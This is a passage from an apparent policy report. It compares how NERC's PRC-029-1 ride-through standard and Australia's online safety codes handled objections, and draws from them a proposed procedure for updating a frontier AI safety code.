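| Grid operators | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Regional reliability bodies | 6 | 0 | 100% | 0.6 | 0.60 |
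| **Total** | **57** | **54** | **51.4%** | **4.1** | **3.07** |

The draft passes when votes are weighted by segment, with 3.07 out of 4.1, or 74.8%, but would fail by headcount, with 51.4%. The generators cast 54% of the votes but carry only 24% of the weight, and the draft would still pass with 70.7% if all sixty voted against it.

They could block it if the transmission owners split ten to ten, which would lower support to 65%, just short of two thirds. The limit on the largest group is also weaker in practice than in the table, because a utility that owns power stations, transmission lines and a local network can vote once in each of those segments.

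### Power plants that disconnect themselves

Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output to the grid's alternating current. A conventional generator is a heavy spinning machine that tends to keep turning through a brief fault on a power line. An inverter responds to a fault according to its settings, and many cut their output or disconnect within a fraction of a second. During a wildfire in California in August 2016, faults on transmission lines led solar plants to drop about 1,200 megawatts this way. NERC had reported on twelve such events by 2022.

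On 19 October 2023, seven years after that fire, FERC issued Order No. 901. It gave NERC until 4 November 2024 to submit standards on how these plants must perform during a disturbance, until November 2025 for standards on data and computer models, and until November 2026 for standards on planning and operations. The first group included a "ride-through" standard, PRC-029-1, which would require plants to stay connected and keep operating while voltage or frequency was abnormal.

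NERC's normal timetable left time for very few failed ballots in those twelve and a half months, so in December 2023 the Standards Committee waived the minimum comment periods. The three drafts of PRC-029-1 that followed were open for comment for 27, 21 and 22 days.

### Three failed ballots

PRC-029-1 got 25.37% approval in its first ballot, in April 2024, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2024). That result is less alarming when compared with other ballots. NERC's *Board Open Meeting Agenda Package* (2024) shows that a companion standard on investigating the same kind of failure got 21.9% that month, and a standard on planning for extreme weather got 18.69% in its first ballot. Companies seem to use the first vote to add force to their comments.

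By August the companion standard had passed with 76.11%. PRC-029-1 had failed again in the summer, and it also failed its third ballot, which closed on 12 August, with 52.89%, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Std Balloting Summary August 30 2024 RRS Meeting* (2024). NERC's *Project 2020-02 Modifications to PRC-024 (Generator Ride-through)* (2024) included a reminder warning voters that this was the last ballot "through traditional mechanisms" and that the board might act.

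NERC's *Summary of Issues and Alternatives Considered, Proposed Reliability Standard PRC-029-1* (2024), a memo to the board and the industry, describes three main objections:

- The definition of "ride-through" required the entire plant to keep operating "in its entirety", which many commenters found too broad and ambiguous.
- Plants had to tolerate wider swings in frequency than IEEE 2800-2022 requires. This is a voluntary engineering standard, and manufacturers were already designing equipment to meet it.
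- Older plants whose hardware could not cope with abnormal voltage could get an exemption, but there was no exemption for frequency.

In every comment period, most commenters asked for some frequency exemption. NERC advised the drafting team that it could not grant one, because Order No. 901 mentioned exemptions only for voltage. The team could therefore reply to the objection each time but could not act on it, and companies kept voting no.

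### The board uses section 321

On 15 August, three days after the third ballot closed, NERC's board invoked section 321. The process has five steps:

1. The board establishes that a ballot has failed to approve a standard that FERC ordered.
2. It directs the Standards Committee and NERC's staff to hold a technical conference on the unresolved issues.
3. They revise the draft and publish a memo on the issues and the alternatives they considered.
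4. The industry votes again. If two thirds are in favour, the draft has passed in the ordinary way. If it gets at least 60%, the board may still consider adopting it.
5. The board examines the whole record, including the minority's objections, before it decides.

NERC had 45 days for this, until 30 September by its own count. The conference took place on 4 and 5 September. Beforehand, NERC asked for evidence of hardware limits and received 21 submissions, six from manufacturers. One panellist estimated that about 20 gigawatts of installed capacity could not meet the frequency limits in the third draft. NERC's survey data showed that about twice as many plants would fail those limits as would fail the IEEE limits.

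The organisers also held straw polls. On the definition of ride-through, 68% preferred the version describing an "ability to withstand" disturbances within defined limits. For older plants, 64% wanted to keep the limits in the existing standard, and for future plants, 90% wanted the IEEE limits.

NERC's staff, representatives of the Standards Committee, some of the drafters and FERC staff then met to decide what to change. They followed the majority only in the last poll. They found the favourite definition too vague for use in several standards, so they adapted the runner-up, which had 16% support. They applied the IEEE limits to older plants too, because most of those plants could already meet them and a lower limit would require less than their equipment could do. Plants that could not comply could apply for an exemption, which now covered frequency as well as voltage. The memo gives these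 reasons, so participants could see why the majority had not prevailed. This was more explanation than the EU Code's participants or the IETF's objectors received.

Panellists had also questioned a requirement to stay connected while frequency changed by up to 5 hertz per second, because nobody had shown that every part of the grid needed it. The requirement stayed in the draft, and the memo gave no separate explanation for it. When FERC later asked the public about that figure, nobody commented on it.

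Voting on the fourth draft ran from 24 September to 4 October, four days past the date in the memo. The draft passed with 77.88% approval and a quorum of 89.51%. The *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standards* (2024) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator, counts 271 votes. The board considered the remaining objections, including those about the cost of compliance and the evidence a plant would need for an exemption, and adopted the standard on 8 October. NERC filed it with FERC on 4 November, the deadline.

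The draft got more than two thirds of the vote, so the board never had to use its power to adopt a standard with only 60% support. Section 321 worked mainly by putting new people in charge of the text and getting manufacturers to supply figures. Some voters may also have given in because they expected the board to act anyway, and the vote count doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

### What FERC approved and what it sent back

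FERC proposed to approve the standard in December 2024 and received twenty sets of comments. Several regional grid operators supported it and welcomed its consistency with the IEEE standard. Ørsted, a wind power developer, asked FERC to send it back, arguing that it could delay or stop projects and leave the grid short of power. Louisiana's utility regulator did not oppose approval but objected that exemptions favoured the owners of older plants and put reliability at risk.

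Other critics objected to the process. Two trade associations, the American Clean Power Association and the Solar Energy Industries Association, pointed out that NERC had added or heavily revised major parts of the standard after the September conference, including the evidence needed for an exemption, without giving them a chance to get those parts changed. The Western Interconnection Regional Advisory Body, which represents western states and provinces on grid reliability, said the process had not allowed full engagement. NERC rejected these complaints in its *Reply Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025), citing the three comment periods, the conference and the final vote.

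FERC approved PRC-029-1 on 24 July 2025, 21 months after it had ordered the standard. Its chairman, Mark Christie, praised NERC's hard work and technical expertise in FERC's *Item E-1* (2025). But the approval came with work to do within twelve months of its taking effect, as FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025) sets out. NERC had to clarify what documents would support an exemption. It also had to decide whether to accommodate two groups of plants:

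- Some plants connect to the grid through high-voltage direct-current equipment, which might overheat if it had to meet the full requirement.
- Other plants were already under development but would not be running when the standard took effect, and so could not get the exemption for existing plants.

FERC said that commenters had not raised the last two concerns in response to its earlier orders, and that these concerns deserved proper discussion at NERC. The documentation problem is harder to excuse, because it was in one of the parts that the trade associations said they had had no real chance to comment on. The rushed final round did produce a defect, but it was fairly easy to fix, since the rest of the standard could take effect in the meantime. The European Commission said it had no such option for the energy clause in the AI Code.

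The industry approved the revised version, PRC-029-2, in July 2026 with 88.12% in favor, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026). The council voted against it, though it had voted for the third draft in 2024.

### Rebuilding the process

Difficulties with PRC-029-1 and with a standard on preparing power plants for winter helped persuade NERC to review its whole procedure for setting standards (Henry, 2025, *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force*). The board set up a task force in February 2025, and the task force published options in July. The options for the ballot included modest changes, a standing body of voters, and replacing the vote with notice and comment (NERC, *White Paper One page Summary*).

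The board accepted the final recommendations in February 2026. A technical committee will assess requests for new standards twice a year, so that drafters don't spend months on unneeded projects. NERC will draw on pools of experts for the drafting, and urgent projects can take a faster route. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that NERC took informal comments on the necessary changes to its rules from 18 May to 17 June.

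The largest change is to the ballot. *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development* (Curry, 2026), an account from the energy services firm NAES, describes replacing the large pool of voters that forms for each standard with a body of around 24. This body would mainly confirm agreement that drafters had already reached with the industry. Curry reports that some utilities fear that standards will be rushed and soon need revision, and that individual companies will have less say.

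WIRAB (2026) supported the reform but advised NERC to reserve fast tracks for limited circumstances, keep regional experts involved, and judge the changes by whether the standards were better as well as quicker. That advice fits the events of 2024, when each ballot lasted about ten days but months went to drafts containing a provision that most commenters opposed and the drafters believed they could not change. Earlier talks with manufacturers and FERC staff would probably have saved more time than a smaller electorate. A small electorate also brings back the risk of a blocking minority. If 24 people had one vote each and approval required two thirds, nine of them could stop any standard.

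NERC can already issue alerts quickly, without a ballot. Since 2022 it has analysed many incidents in which data centres and other large computing loads suddenly disconnected from the grid, which planning studies had not predicted. In April 2026 the board approved an alert listing "essential actions" for grid companies, according to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026). The chief executive could still change the text in response to feedback, and NERC planned to publish it within about three weeks. Companies have to report what they have done, which puts pressure on them to act, but an alert doesn't bind them as a standard does.

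### How far this resembles frontier AI

NERC, the grid regulator, depended on a few firms for its facts, as an AI regulator would. It could not tell how many plants would fail its frequency limits until manufacturers described their equipment, and the manufacturers worried about trade secrets. The fourth draft let plant owners withhold proprietary details from everyone except the body that enforces the standard. A frontier developer asked to show how its safeguards work would want similar protection.

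Failures in the power grid and in frontier AI can both cause severe harm beyond the company at fault, but companies' incentives differ. A power plant that disconnects can destabilise its neighbours within seconds, so grid companies have a direct interest in one another's compliance, and transmission owners have reason to vote for rules that generators dislike. An AI developer whose rival causes a disaster may suffer from the public reaction but may also gain customers.

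Grid engineering is much more mature than frontier AI safety. When the industry rejected NERC's limits, drafters could fall back on a published IEEE standard with limits in volts, hertz and seconds, and could check those limits against twelve investigated events. Drafters of a frontier AI code often have no agreed test, so a vote against a clause may leave them with nothing to put in its place.

A company that votes against a NERC standard must still obey it once it takes effect, and a generating company can avoid it only if it stops running its plant. AI developers could refuse to sign the EU Code, which gave them influence that generating companies lack.

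Segment weighting would also need voters other than the developers. Under NERC's formula, five frontier developers would carry half the weight of a full segment, and the result would depend on who voted in the other segments. The grid already has transmission owners, large customers and state regulators with staff who can understand a technical draft. For AI, a public authority would have to decide which groups should have a segment and probably pay some of them to take part.

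## Australia's online safety codes: what happens when the regulator refuses an industry code

In Australia, technology industry associations write the online safety codes, and one official, the eSafety Commissioner, decides whether each code is good enough to become binding. The companies have no vote, unlike the American power companies that voted down NERC's ride-through standard three times before the board stepped in. In 2023 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, refused two of the eight codes submitted, published her reasons and wrote her own rules instead. She sent back a third code because search engines were adding generative AI while the associations were finishing it.

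### How a code becomes binding

The Online Safety Act 2021 divides the online industry into eight sections, such as social media, search engines, app stores and internet providers. The eSafety Commissioner sends a notice to the associations that represent a section, asking for a code on particular matters, and gives them at least 120 days. The associations publish a draft, give the public and the companies in that section at least 30 days to comment, and consider the comments. They must also consult the Commissioner.

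The eSafety Commissioner may register an industry code if she is satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards" on matters of substantial relevance to the community. A registered code binds every company in that section of the industry, including those that took no part in drafting it. A company can't opt out the way Meta did with the EU Code, and a breach can cost it up to A$49.5 million.

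Section 145, which the Federal Court judgment *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (Raper, 2026) quotes in full, lets the Commissioner write an "industry standard" if the associations ignore her notice, miss a progress target, submit a draft with inadequate safeguards, or submit a code that she then refuses. She can therefore act well before a final deadline, whereas the European Commission's power to replace the AI code had no early trigger. She can also replace a code that has been on the register for at least 180 days, if she finds it deficient and the associations don't fix it in time.

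When the eSafety Commissioner writes a standard, it needs its own public consultation, and Parliament can strike it down. Parliament can't strike down a code written by industry, according to the Commissioner's *eSafety statement regarding industry codes and standards*.

### Eight codes and three outcomes

The first round covered the worst material, such as child sexual abuse, terrorist propaganda and extreme violence. The Commissioner sent notices on 11 April 2022 asking for codes by 9 September, and later extended the deadline to 18 November. Six associations formed a steering group and submitted eight draft codes on the new deadline.

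On 9 February 2023 the eSafety Commissioner told the associations that the drafts were unlikely to pass. Her letter on messaging services, *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023), set out the changes she wanted, measure by measure. For example, the draft required only very large services to look for known images of child abuse, and she wanted smaller high-risk services to do so too. She pointed out that Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had already endorsed voluntary principles that went further than the draft. She repeated that she intended to write a standard for any section whose code she refused.

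The associations published the letters on 22 February, held a second consultation and resubmitted all eight codes on 31 March. Inman Grant announced her decisions two months later.

| Section | Decision, 31 May 2023 | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, app stores, hosting, internet access, equipment | Codes accepted | 16 December 2023 |
| Search engines | Decision reserved | 12 March 2024 |
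| Messaging, email, online games, dating | Code refused | 22 December 2024, as a standard |
| Apps, websites, file storage | Code refused | 22 December 2024, as a standard |

Because each section of the industry had its own code, the argument over file storage did not delay the rules for social media. The February letters seem to have worked, since the Commissioner accepted five codes after what she described in eSafety's announcement as "significant amendments".

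### An objection, an answer and a reply

The eSafety Commissioner's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for refusing the code on apps, websites and storage records one dispute from beginning to end. Her office had suggested that storage services such as iCloud should detect known child abuse images and terrorist material. The associations said they could not agree "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings".

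The Commissioner replied that suitable tools already existed. In "hash matching", specialist organisations identify illegal images and give each one a digital fingerprint. A storage service then checks the fingerprints of its users' files against a list of these. The software doesn't examine what the other pictures show, and some large storage services already used it. This is a good answer for ordinary storage but a weaker one for end-to-end encrypted services, where the provider can't read the files to fingerprint them. The Commissioner had acknowledged in February that encryption limits the technologies a provider can use.

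Her other main objection was that the code would have excused services from enforcing their own policies if they said they could not check reported material. The Commissioner accepted that some services might be unable to tell what they were storing, but said that each would judge its ability by its existing design and never have to change that design. She listed steps these services could still take, such as making enquiries or warning the user.

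The regulator answered objections to the codes by giving reasons like these for refusing them. Campaigners who had called the codes too weak learned which of their points she accepted, while companies and privacy groups learned what they would have to rebut when she wrote a standard.

### Generative AI and the search engine code

The search engine code became outdated while the associations were still revising it. On 9 February, in *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code*, Inman Grant (2023) asked them for a firmer commitment to improving search algorithms and for fuller compliance reports, due within two months of a request instead of six. She did not mention generative AI, although Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine that same week. Google announced AI-written answers in its search results in May, about six weeks after the associations resubmitted the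 code.

On 31 May the Commissioner reserved her decision and gave the associations four weeks to deal with AI. They sent a revised code on 6 July, her office commented on it, and they sent another on 14 August. She accepted that version on 8 September and registered it on 12 September, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for this code and her later timeline. Redrafting and review took 15 weeks, and the code came into force about three months after the first five codes.

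The final code defines search to include any feature that uses AI. Companies have to take steps to keep child abuse material out of AI-written answers, reduce the risks from synthetic images and make clear when a user is dealing with AI. They must also review the risks before they add any feature that would significantly increase them. The microbiologist wanted clause 12 to do much the same.

Inman Grant later said in the eSafety Commissioner's *Search engines will need to take steps to tackle child sexual abuse* that the original code "would have been out of date before it commenced". Sending the code back was also quicker than registering it and correcting it afterwards. If she had registered the old text with the other codes on 16 June, she could not have started to replace it with a standard until December, and would then have had to consult the public on the new text.

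The AI clauses were added quickly, and the eSafety Commissioner's chronology shows no further public consultation on them. She seems to have treated the two earlier rounds as enough, although the clauses did not exist then. The associations that wrote the code also represented companies such as Google and Microsoft, whose plans had made it obsolete. The Commissioner's *Development of Phase 2 Industry Codes under the Online Safety Act* (2024), a position paper for the next round of codes, counts industry's knowledge of its future products as an advantage of letting it draft, but this draft did not include that knowledge until the regulator asked for it.

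### Who answered the public

The associations ran the consultations and answered the submissions. The Act requires only that they give "consideration" to the submissions they receive. Their first consultation, in September 2022, lasted 30 days and drew 88 submissions. When they gave the Commissioner the codes in November 2022, they included a log of the submissions and their responses. Their second consultation, in March 2023, drew 25 submissions.

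The critics mostly wanted stricter codes and better consultation. Collective Shout, which campaigns against sexual exploitation, made 17 recommendations, including time limits for dealing with complaints, and wrote in *Protect children from porn and predators* that the first drafts left "major loopholes". The consumer body ACCAN complained about the short consultation and warned that consulting consumers "cannot be an afterthought". In March, WESNET, the national body for specialist domestic violence services, repeated its October comments in its *Submission on Online Safety Codes* (2023), which suggests that the first answer had not satisfied it.

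Parliament wanted associations to write the codes because they know the services, and the Commissioner can reject their work, so industry's control of the text is not in itself a reason to condemn the system. But the associations were judging objections to rules for their own members, and a log does not remove that conflict of interest. The workload does not excuse their brief answers either. At two hours each, reasoned replies to all 88 submissions would have taken one person about 22 working days, and the associations had about six weeks between the end of the consultation and the deadline.

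The Commissioner's review partly made up for this. For instance, she took up the complaint that the detection duties were weak. Critics whose objections she didn't share still had only the associations' answer.

The second consultation closed on 23 March 2023, according to How's *Industry makes last attempt at online safety codes*, which left only eight days to consider the submissions and finish eight codes. Companies also told the Commissioner that 30 days was too short. In her 2024 position paper, she encouraged the associations to consult for longer, publish every submission promptly and explain what they had changed in response. These were expectations, not legal duties, but she could consider them when deciding whether to register a code.

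### What the refusals cost each side

The Commissioner's office published two draft standards on 20 November 2023, almost six months after the refusals. They covered abuse material made with generative AI as well as real images. This time the office ran the consultation itself, and published a summary of the feedback in March 2024.

The main objection was now that the drafts went too far. Digital Rights Watch's *Submission* (2024) argued that they had no safeguards for encryption, so encrypted services would have to undermine their users' security to comply. Companies said that an exception for measures that were not "technically feasible" was too narrow, while other commenters feared that it would let companies escape duties they could meet. The office left the phrase undefined, added an exception for measures that were not reasonably practicable, and gave the Commissioner the power to demand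 a report justifying any exception a company claims. Under the final standards, providers also do not have to weaken end-to-end encryption.

Both standards came into force on 22 December 2024, nearly 19 months after the refusals and a year after the first five codes. By not offering enough, companies in the two refused sections gained roughly a year without the rules. But they lost control of the wording, and the standards imposed a duty to detect known material, which their associations had resisted. The power to impose a standard limits what companies can gain by stalling, but the public still went without the rules for that year. Because a standard takes so long, a regulator has good reason to give the associations another chance, and the associations probably know this.

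### The 2025 codes and AI companions

The second round of codes, meant to keep children away from pornography, violence and material on self-harm, shows how many extra chances a regulator may give. The associations said they needed at least twelve months. The Commissioner issued notices on 1 July 2024 with a deadline of 19 December, then extended it twice. The associations submitted drafts in February and March 2025, and in April she told them the drafts were still inadequate.

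One of her objections was that the drafts did not sufficiently address AI chatbots and "companions", which act as a friend or partner, simulating sexualised conversations with children. In 2024 she had asked the associations to allow for new technology, citing the search engine code, but their drafts had again failed to keep up with new technology. The eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety receives final draft industry codes to protect children from porn* gives 20 May as the deadline for revisions. Internal emails that the eSafety Commissioner (2025) later released show staff "wary" of another request for more time. The final drafts arrived after ten and a half months, closer to the associations' estimate than to hers.

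In June the eSafety Commissioner accepted three of the nine codes, covering search engines, internet access and business hosting. Everingham reported in *eSafety Commissioner to register three adult content codes* that she asked for more commitments on the rest, including on AI systems. She registered the other six in September, so this time the prospect of a refusal was enough to get codes she would accept. Certain services, including AI companions that can produce sexual material, must now check that users are adults before giving them access to such material.

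The search engine code attracted attention only after the Commissioner had accepted it. It requires age checks for people logged in to an account. By September she was defending it before a parliamentary inquiry, in *Inquiry into the Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (eSafety Commissioner, 2025). The consultation had run in October and November 2024, so many objectors had missed it. Parliament could investigate the code but not strike it down.

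The last six codes, including the rules for AI companions, came into force in March 2026. They have been in force for less than nine months, which is too short to show whether they protect children. Anyone can complain to the Commissioner's office about a service that breaks a code, but the office says it can't resolve disputes between a service and an individual user. AustLII's *Online Content and Services* reports that a review of the Act has also recommended a broader duty of care for online platforms, which would make companies responsible for foreseeable harm whether or not a code mentions it.

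### X Corp's challenge to the messaging standard

In *A Safer, More Centralised Australian Internet* (2022), Mark Nottingham, an expert on internet standards, was less worried about industry's influence than about whether there were enough checks on the Commissioner, but he praised the way she had used her powers up to then. In August 2026 the Federal Court limited those powers.

The case arose from a change that the eSafety Commissioner's office made after consultation. Under the draft messaging standard, a service that fell under two sets of rules would follow only the set closest to its main function. DIGI, an association of large technology companies that includes X Corp, called this test confusing and asked for the wording in the existing codes, which was based on a service's main purpose. The office instead deleted the test, so that the standard would override any code. Staff wrote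 in an internal email that they wanted to stop "forum shopping", in which companies choose the easier rules. The office registered the standard without first publishing the new clause for comment.

X Corp already followed the social media code and went to court to avoid the messaging standard, which would have applied because X users can message one another. On 12 August 2026 Justice Raper ruled that a service cannot belong to both sections under the Act. X is a social media service, so the standard does not apply to it. She wrote that allowing the Commissioner to apply a standard to a company already under another section's code would "effectively bypass the consultative industry-led model".

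The judge did not decide whether the office should have consulted again on the new clause. The Commissioner can still write a standard for social media if she finds the social media code deficient and the associations do not fix it. The 2025 codes may avoid the problem because they include a separate code for the messaging features of social media. The ruling is a bigger problem for the 2024 standard, because in November 2024 the office told social networks with a chat function to follow that standard instead of the social media code. The judge's reasoning would cover those networks as well as X.

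## What the cases have in common, and a procedure for a frontier AI safety code

The seven questions set at the start now have answers for every case. The first table covers the drafting stage, up to the decision.

| Case | Who may comment | Does each comment get a reply? | Who decides | Deadline, and what happens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Code | Participants accepted in 2024 | No, only through the next draft | Thirteen independent experts, then the Commission and member states | 2 May 2025; from August the Commission could write its own rules |
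| ISO and IEC | National bodies and approved liaisons | Yes, but sometimes without a reason | Committee leaders, then a vote of national bodies | 36 months, then cancellation |
| European AI standards | Anyone, through a national body | Yes, but not in public | A vote of national bodies, then the Commission | Set by the Commission, which can write its own specifications |
| IETF | Anyone | Objections should get an answer on a public list | Working group chairs, then the IESG | None |
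| US federal rules | Anyone | Only significant comments | The agency | Usually none |
| US power grid | Anyone affected | Yes, in public | An industry ballot, then NERC's board and FERC | Set by FERC; the board can take over the draft |
| Australian online safety codes | Anyone | Drafters must only consider comments | The eSafety Commissioner | Set in her notice; she can write a standard |

The second covers people who lose the argument.

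| Case | Who hears an appeal | Does work continue? | Comments left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Code | Nobody inside the process; the Ombudsman can make recommendations | Yes | Closed on publication |
| ISO and IEC | A management board, then the ISO Council or IEC Board | Yes, up to publication | Kept for the next review |
| European AI standards | The Commission, if a government or the Parliament objects to a citation | Yes | Resolved before the second vote, unless the bodies skip it |
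| IETF | Area director, IESG, then IAB | Yes | No fixed rule |
| US federal rules | Federal courts | Yes, unless a court suspends the rule | One unanswered significant comment can sink the rule |
| US power grid | FERC, then a federal appeals court | Yes | FERC can send points back with a date |
| Australian online safety codes | The Federal Court | Yes, for the other sections of the industry | The Commissioner can reopen a weak code after 180 days |

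Five of the seven bodies expect drafters to answer objections, in varying detail. The drafters of the EU Code and the Australian codes only had to take comments into account. None of the seven requires drafters to reach agreement with everyone who objects. Each gives someone the authority to close a question, and objections dragged on where they were slow to use it. NERC lost three ballots before its board stepped in, and at the IETF nobody ruled on the merits of Bernstein's complaint for 200 days.

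### Who closes a question, and who checks

The cases differ most in what the people who resolve objections stand to gain. Ecma answered comments on a standard it had proposed, and Australia's industry associations answered comments on rules for their own members. ISO committee leaders and IETF chairs are more neutral, but they judge whether their own handling of an objection was adequate. FERC's commissioners and the eSafety Commissioner are public officials who publish their reasons.

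Reviewers have different faults. IETF reviewers are close colleagues of the people they review, and their review took fourteen months. American judges are independent, but the Supreme Court suspended an entire smog plan because one explanation was missing. The European Commission says it can't rule on any individual clause of the AI Code. The D.C. Circuit handled net neutrality better, and FERC handled the ride-through standard better, because each sent back the faulty points and left the rest in force.

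A frontier AI code therefore needs a reviewer from outside the drafting group who can send a single clause back and must decide by a fixed date. None of the seven cases quite combines all three features.

### What is peculiar to frontier AI

Very few companies are subject to such a code. The expert statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code assumes that only 5 to 15 developers will have to follow it. ISO's test for sustained opposition is whether it comes from "an important part of the interests concerned". Among so few developers, three or four firms acting together always meet that test, but a lone scientist never does. The statement also warns that the Act's compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, so the group may grow.

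The same few companies hold most of the evidence. GovAI, a research organisation, found in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that developers have considerable discretion in evaluating and reporting biological risks, and that their methods, baselines and formats differ too much to compare easily. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose that they made these decisions. If a developer objects that a proposed test is useless, an outsider usually can't check whether that is true.

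Some comments would be dangerous to publish. If the microbiologist had found that the tests in clause 12 miss a route to a pathogen, publishing the comment in a public log would reveal that route. Trade secrets raise a different problem, because a company benefits from secrecy and so has a reason to claim too much of it.

AI also changes faster than standards bodies work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that standards update over years while capabilities transform within months. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) considers speed the main challenge in setting AI standards, and reports that industry urgently wants standards bodies to move faster. But companies also need rules that stay the same long enough to follow. When the chairs of the EU Code promised "rapid updating" in their third draft, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson asked them to mention the need for stable regulation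 as well (Bryson, 2025, *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*).

Finally, signatories to the EU Code may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will invite them to sign each updated text, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). A power company that loses a NERC ballot must still obey the standard, but an AI developer that dislikes an update can stay on the old version, at least until the Commission says that version is no longer good enough.

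### Published proposals

The most concrete proposal for updating a code comes from the people who wrote the EU's. In their July 2025 statement, the safety chapter's chairs asked the European Commission for three things:

- a review on a regular cycle, such as every two years, with input from stakeholders and independent experts but less depth than the original drafting
- emergency updates that could take effect immediately, in very rare and exceptional cases
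- continuing guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the technology changes

The Commission has adopted part of this. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may propose a streamlined process for updates. Regular updates had support from quite different organisations when the chairs first raised the idea in the third draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, hoped they would make a weak code stronger over time. Hugging Face, in its comments on that draft (*EU AI Act*), called updates essential because they would let companies concentrate on immediate risks instead of having to predict the technology years ahead.

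If every signatory must sign a new text before it applies, an emergency update can't take effect immediately, and the developers most likely to need it could decline to sign.

Other proposals concern who should write the rules. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that bodies such as ISO, IEC or NIST write a shared list of the early capabilities that lead to dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, could first reach a preliminary consensus. That would probably be quick, but it would let the regulated firms settle the terms before anyone else could comment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency to set safeguard standards and inspect developers. It predicts that multinational companies will support this, since rules that match across countries cost less to follow.

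*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests an independent body that would accredit auditors, investigate failures and fine offenders. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a smaller body with members from AI safety research, institutional investment, law or supervision, a sector that uses AI, and a field with long experience of accountability, such as public health. The members would read laboratories' answers to questions about who controls them and say publicly whether the answers hold up. They could not stop a laboratory, but everyone would see that it had gone ahead without an answer. The body would dissolve after two years if no laboratory or fund had taken part.

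### A procedure in twelve steps

The review cycle, the emergency update and the model for the appeal panel come from the proposals, and the steps for handling individual comments come from the seven cases. The time limits are choices that a drafting group could change.

| Step | Rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Comment | Name the clause, give a reason, propose text; four weeks | ISO and IEC's rule for votes against |
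| 2. Grouping | One entry for each distinct argument; commenters have a week to say they are in the wrong group | Ecma's editors; NERC's request to report overlooked comments |
| 3. Public log | A disposition and a reason for every entry | NERC's published replies; California law |
| 4. Confidential channel | Full version for the drafters, summary for the public | US export control rules |
| 5. Time limit | Six weeks to answer | ISO and IEC's limits on each stage |
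| 6. Sustained opposition | An objection qualifies by its support or by its substance | ISO and IEC, combined with Resnick's guidance for the IETF |
| 7. Appeal | Three outsiders, 30 days, one clause at a time | *Who Can Say No?* for the small mixed panel; the net neutrality case for the remedy |
| 8. Continuity | Undisputed text takes effect during an appeal | ISO, IEC and the IETF |
| 9. Provisional measures | Take effect at once, expire after six months | The EU chairs' emergency update; the expiry date answers a weakness in US interim rules |
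| 10. Leftovers | An answer within twelve months of adoption | FERC's order on the ride-through standard |
| 11. Backstop | The public authority can write the disputed clause itself | Australia; Article 56 of the AI Act |
| 12. Review | Every two years | The EU chairs; the Commission |

Under step 4, a company protects a secret by filing a confidential and a public version of its comment, as in US export control rulemaking. For a hazardous finding, the secretariat should write the public summary with a specialist's help, because the person who found the problem may not know how much a description gives away. The summary has to show what kind of evidence there is and which side it supports, so that the drafters can cite it in a disposition and everyone else at least knows why an argument failed.

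The test in step 6 needs two routes because there are so few firms. After the drafters reply, the objector must explain what is wrong with the reply. The objection then counts as sustained if at least a quarter of the signatories, or a comparable share of another affected group, maintain it. It also counts, whoever makes it, if it identifies a specific way the clause would fail to prevent severe harm or could not work in practice, and the drafters have not dealt with that point. The microbiologist's objection would qualify by the second route. A developer's repeated objection that testing is expensive would not qualify unless two or three others joined in.

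Objectors who sustain their opposition get a meeting with the drafters, a published statement of why the drafters are going ahead, and the right to appeal, but their opposition doesn't block the text.

The panel in step 7 should ask whether the drafters answered the objection and whether the evidence could support their reason. Checking only procedure would let a well-argued mistake through, but the panel should not decide the science afresh. It should consider only points that the objector made clearly in the log, because *Ohio v. EPA* created an incentive to write obscure comments. The drafters should be able to supply a missing explanation within fourteen days, a chance that EPA did not get.

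Step 9 requires each signatory to agree, on joining, that a provisional measure applies to it for up to six months without a further signature. A signatory could still withdraw from the code, but it would have to do so publicly, just after the authority had declared an emergency. If the drafters wanted to keep a measure, it would go through the ordinary steps before it expired.

When the AI Office explains to signatories what a clause means, the explanation may change what they have to do. Any guidance that does this should go in the log and be open to comment, even if it applies in the meantime.

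### The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

The EU could base an appeal panel on advisory bodies it already has. In June 2026 the Commission appointed two under the AI Act, a Scientific Panel of independent experts and an Advisory Forum of stakeholders.

The Scientific Panel is the better candidate. Its 60 members can't work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a task can go to a rapporteur and two contributors, which is about the right size for an appeal. With the support of a third of the members, the rapporteur can ask for documents from a developer. The AI Office has two weeks to process the request or ask for more information. If it agrees, only those three people see the documents, which would let appellants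 rely on confidential evidence without showing it to competitors.

The regulation doesn't give the Panel a role in appeals, though. The Commission would have to amend it, or ask the Panel for an opinion on each disputed clause as advice. The AI Office could reject such an opinion, but the Panel's secretariat must normally publish it, so the rejection would be public. The Panel would then have roughly the power that *Who Can Say No?* describes.

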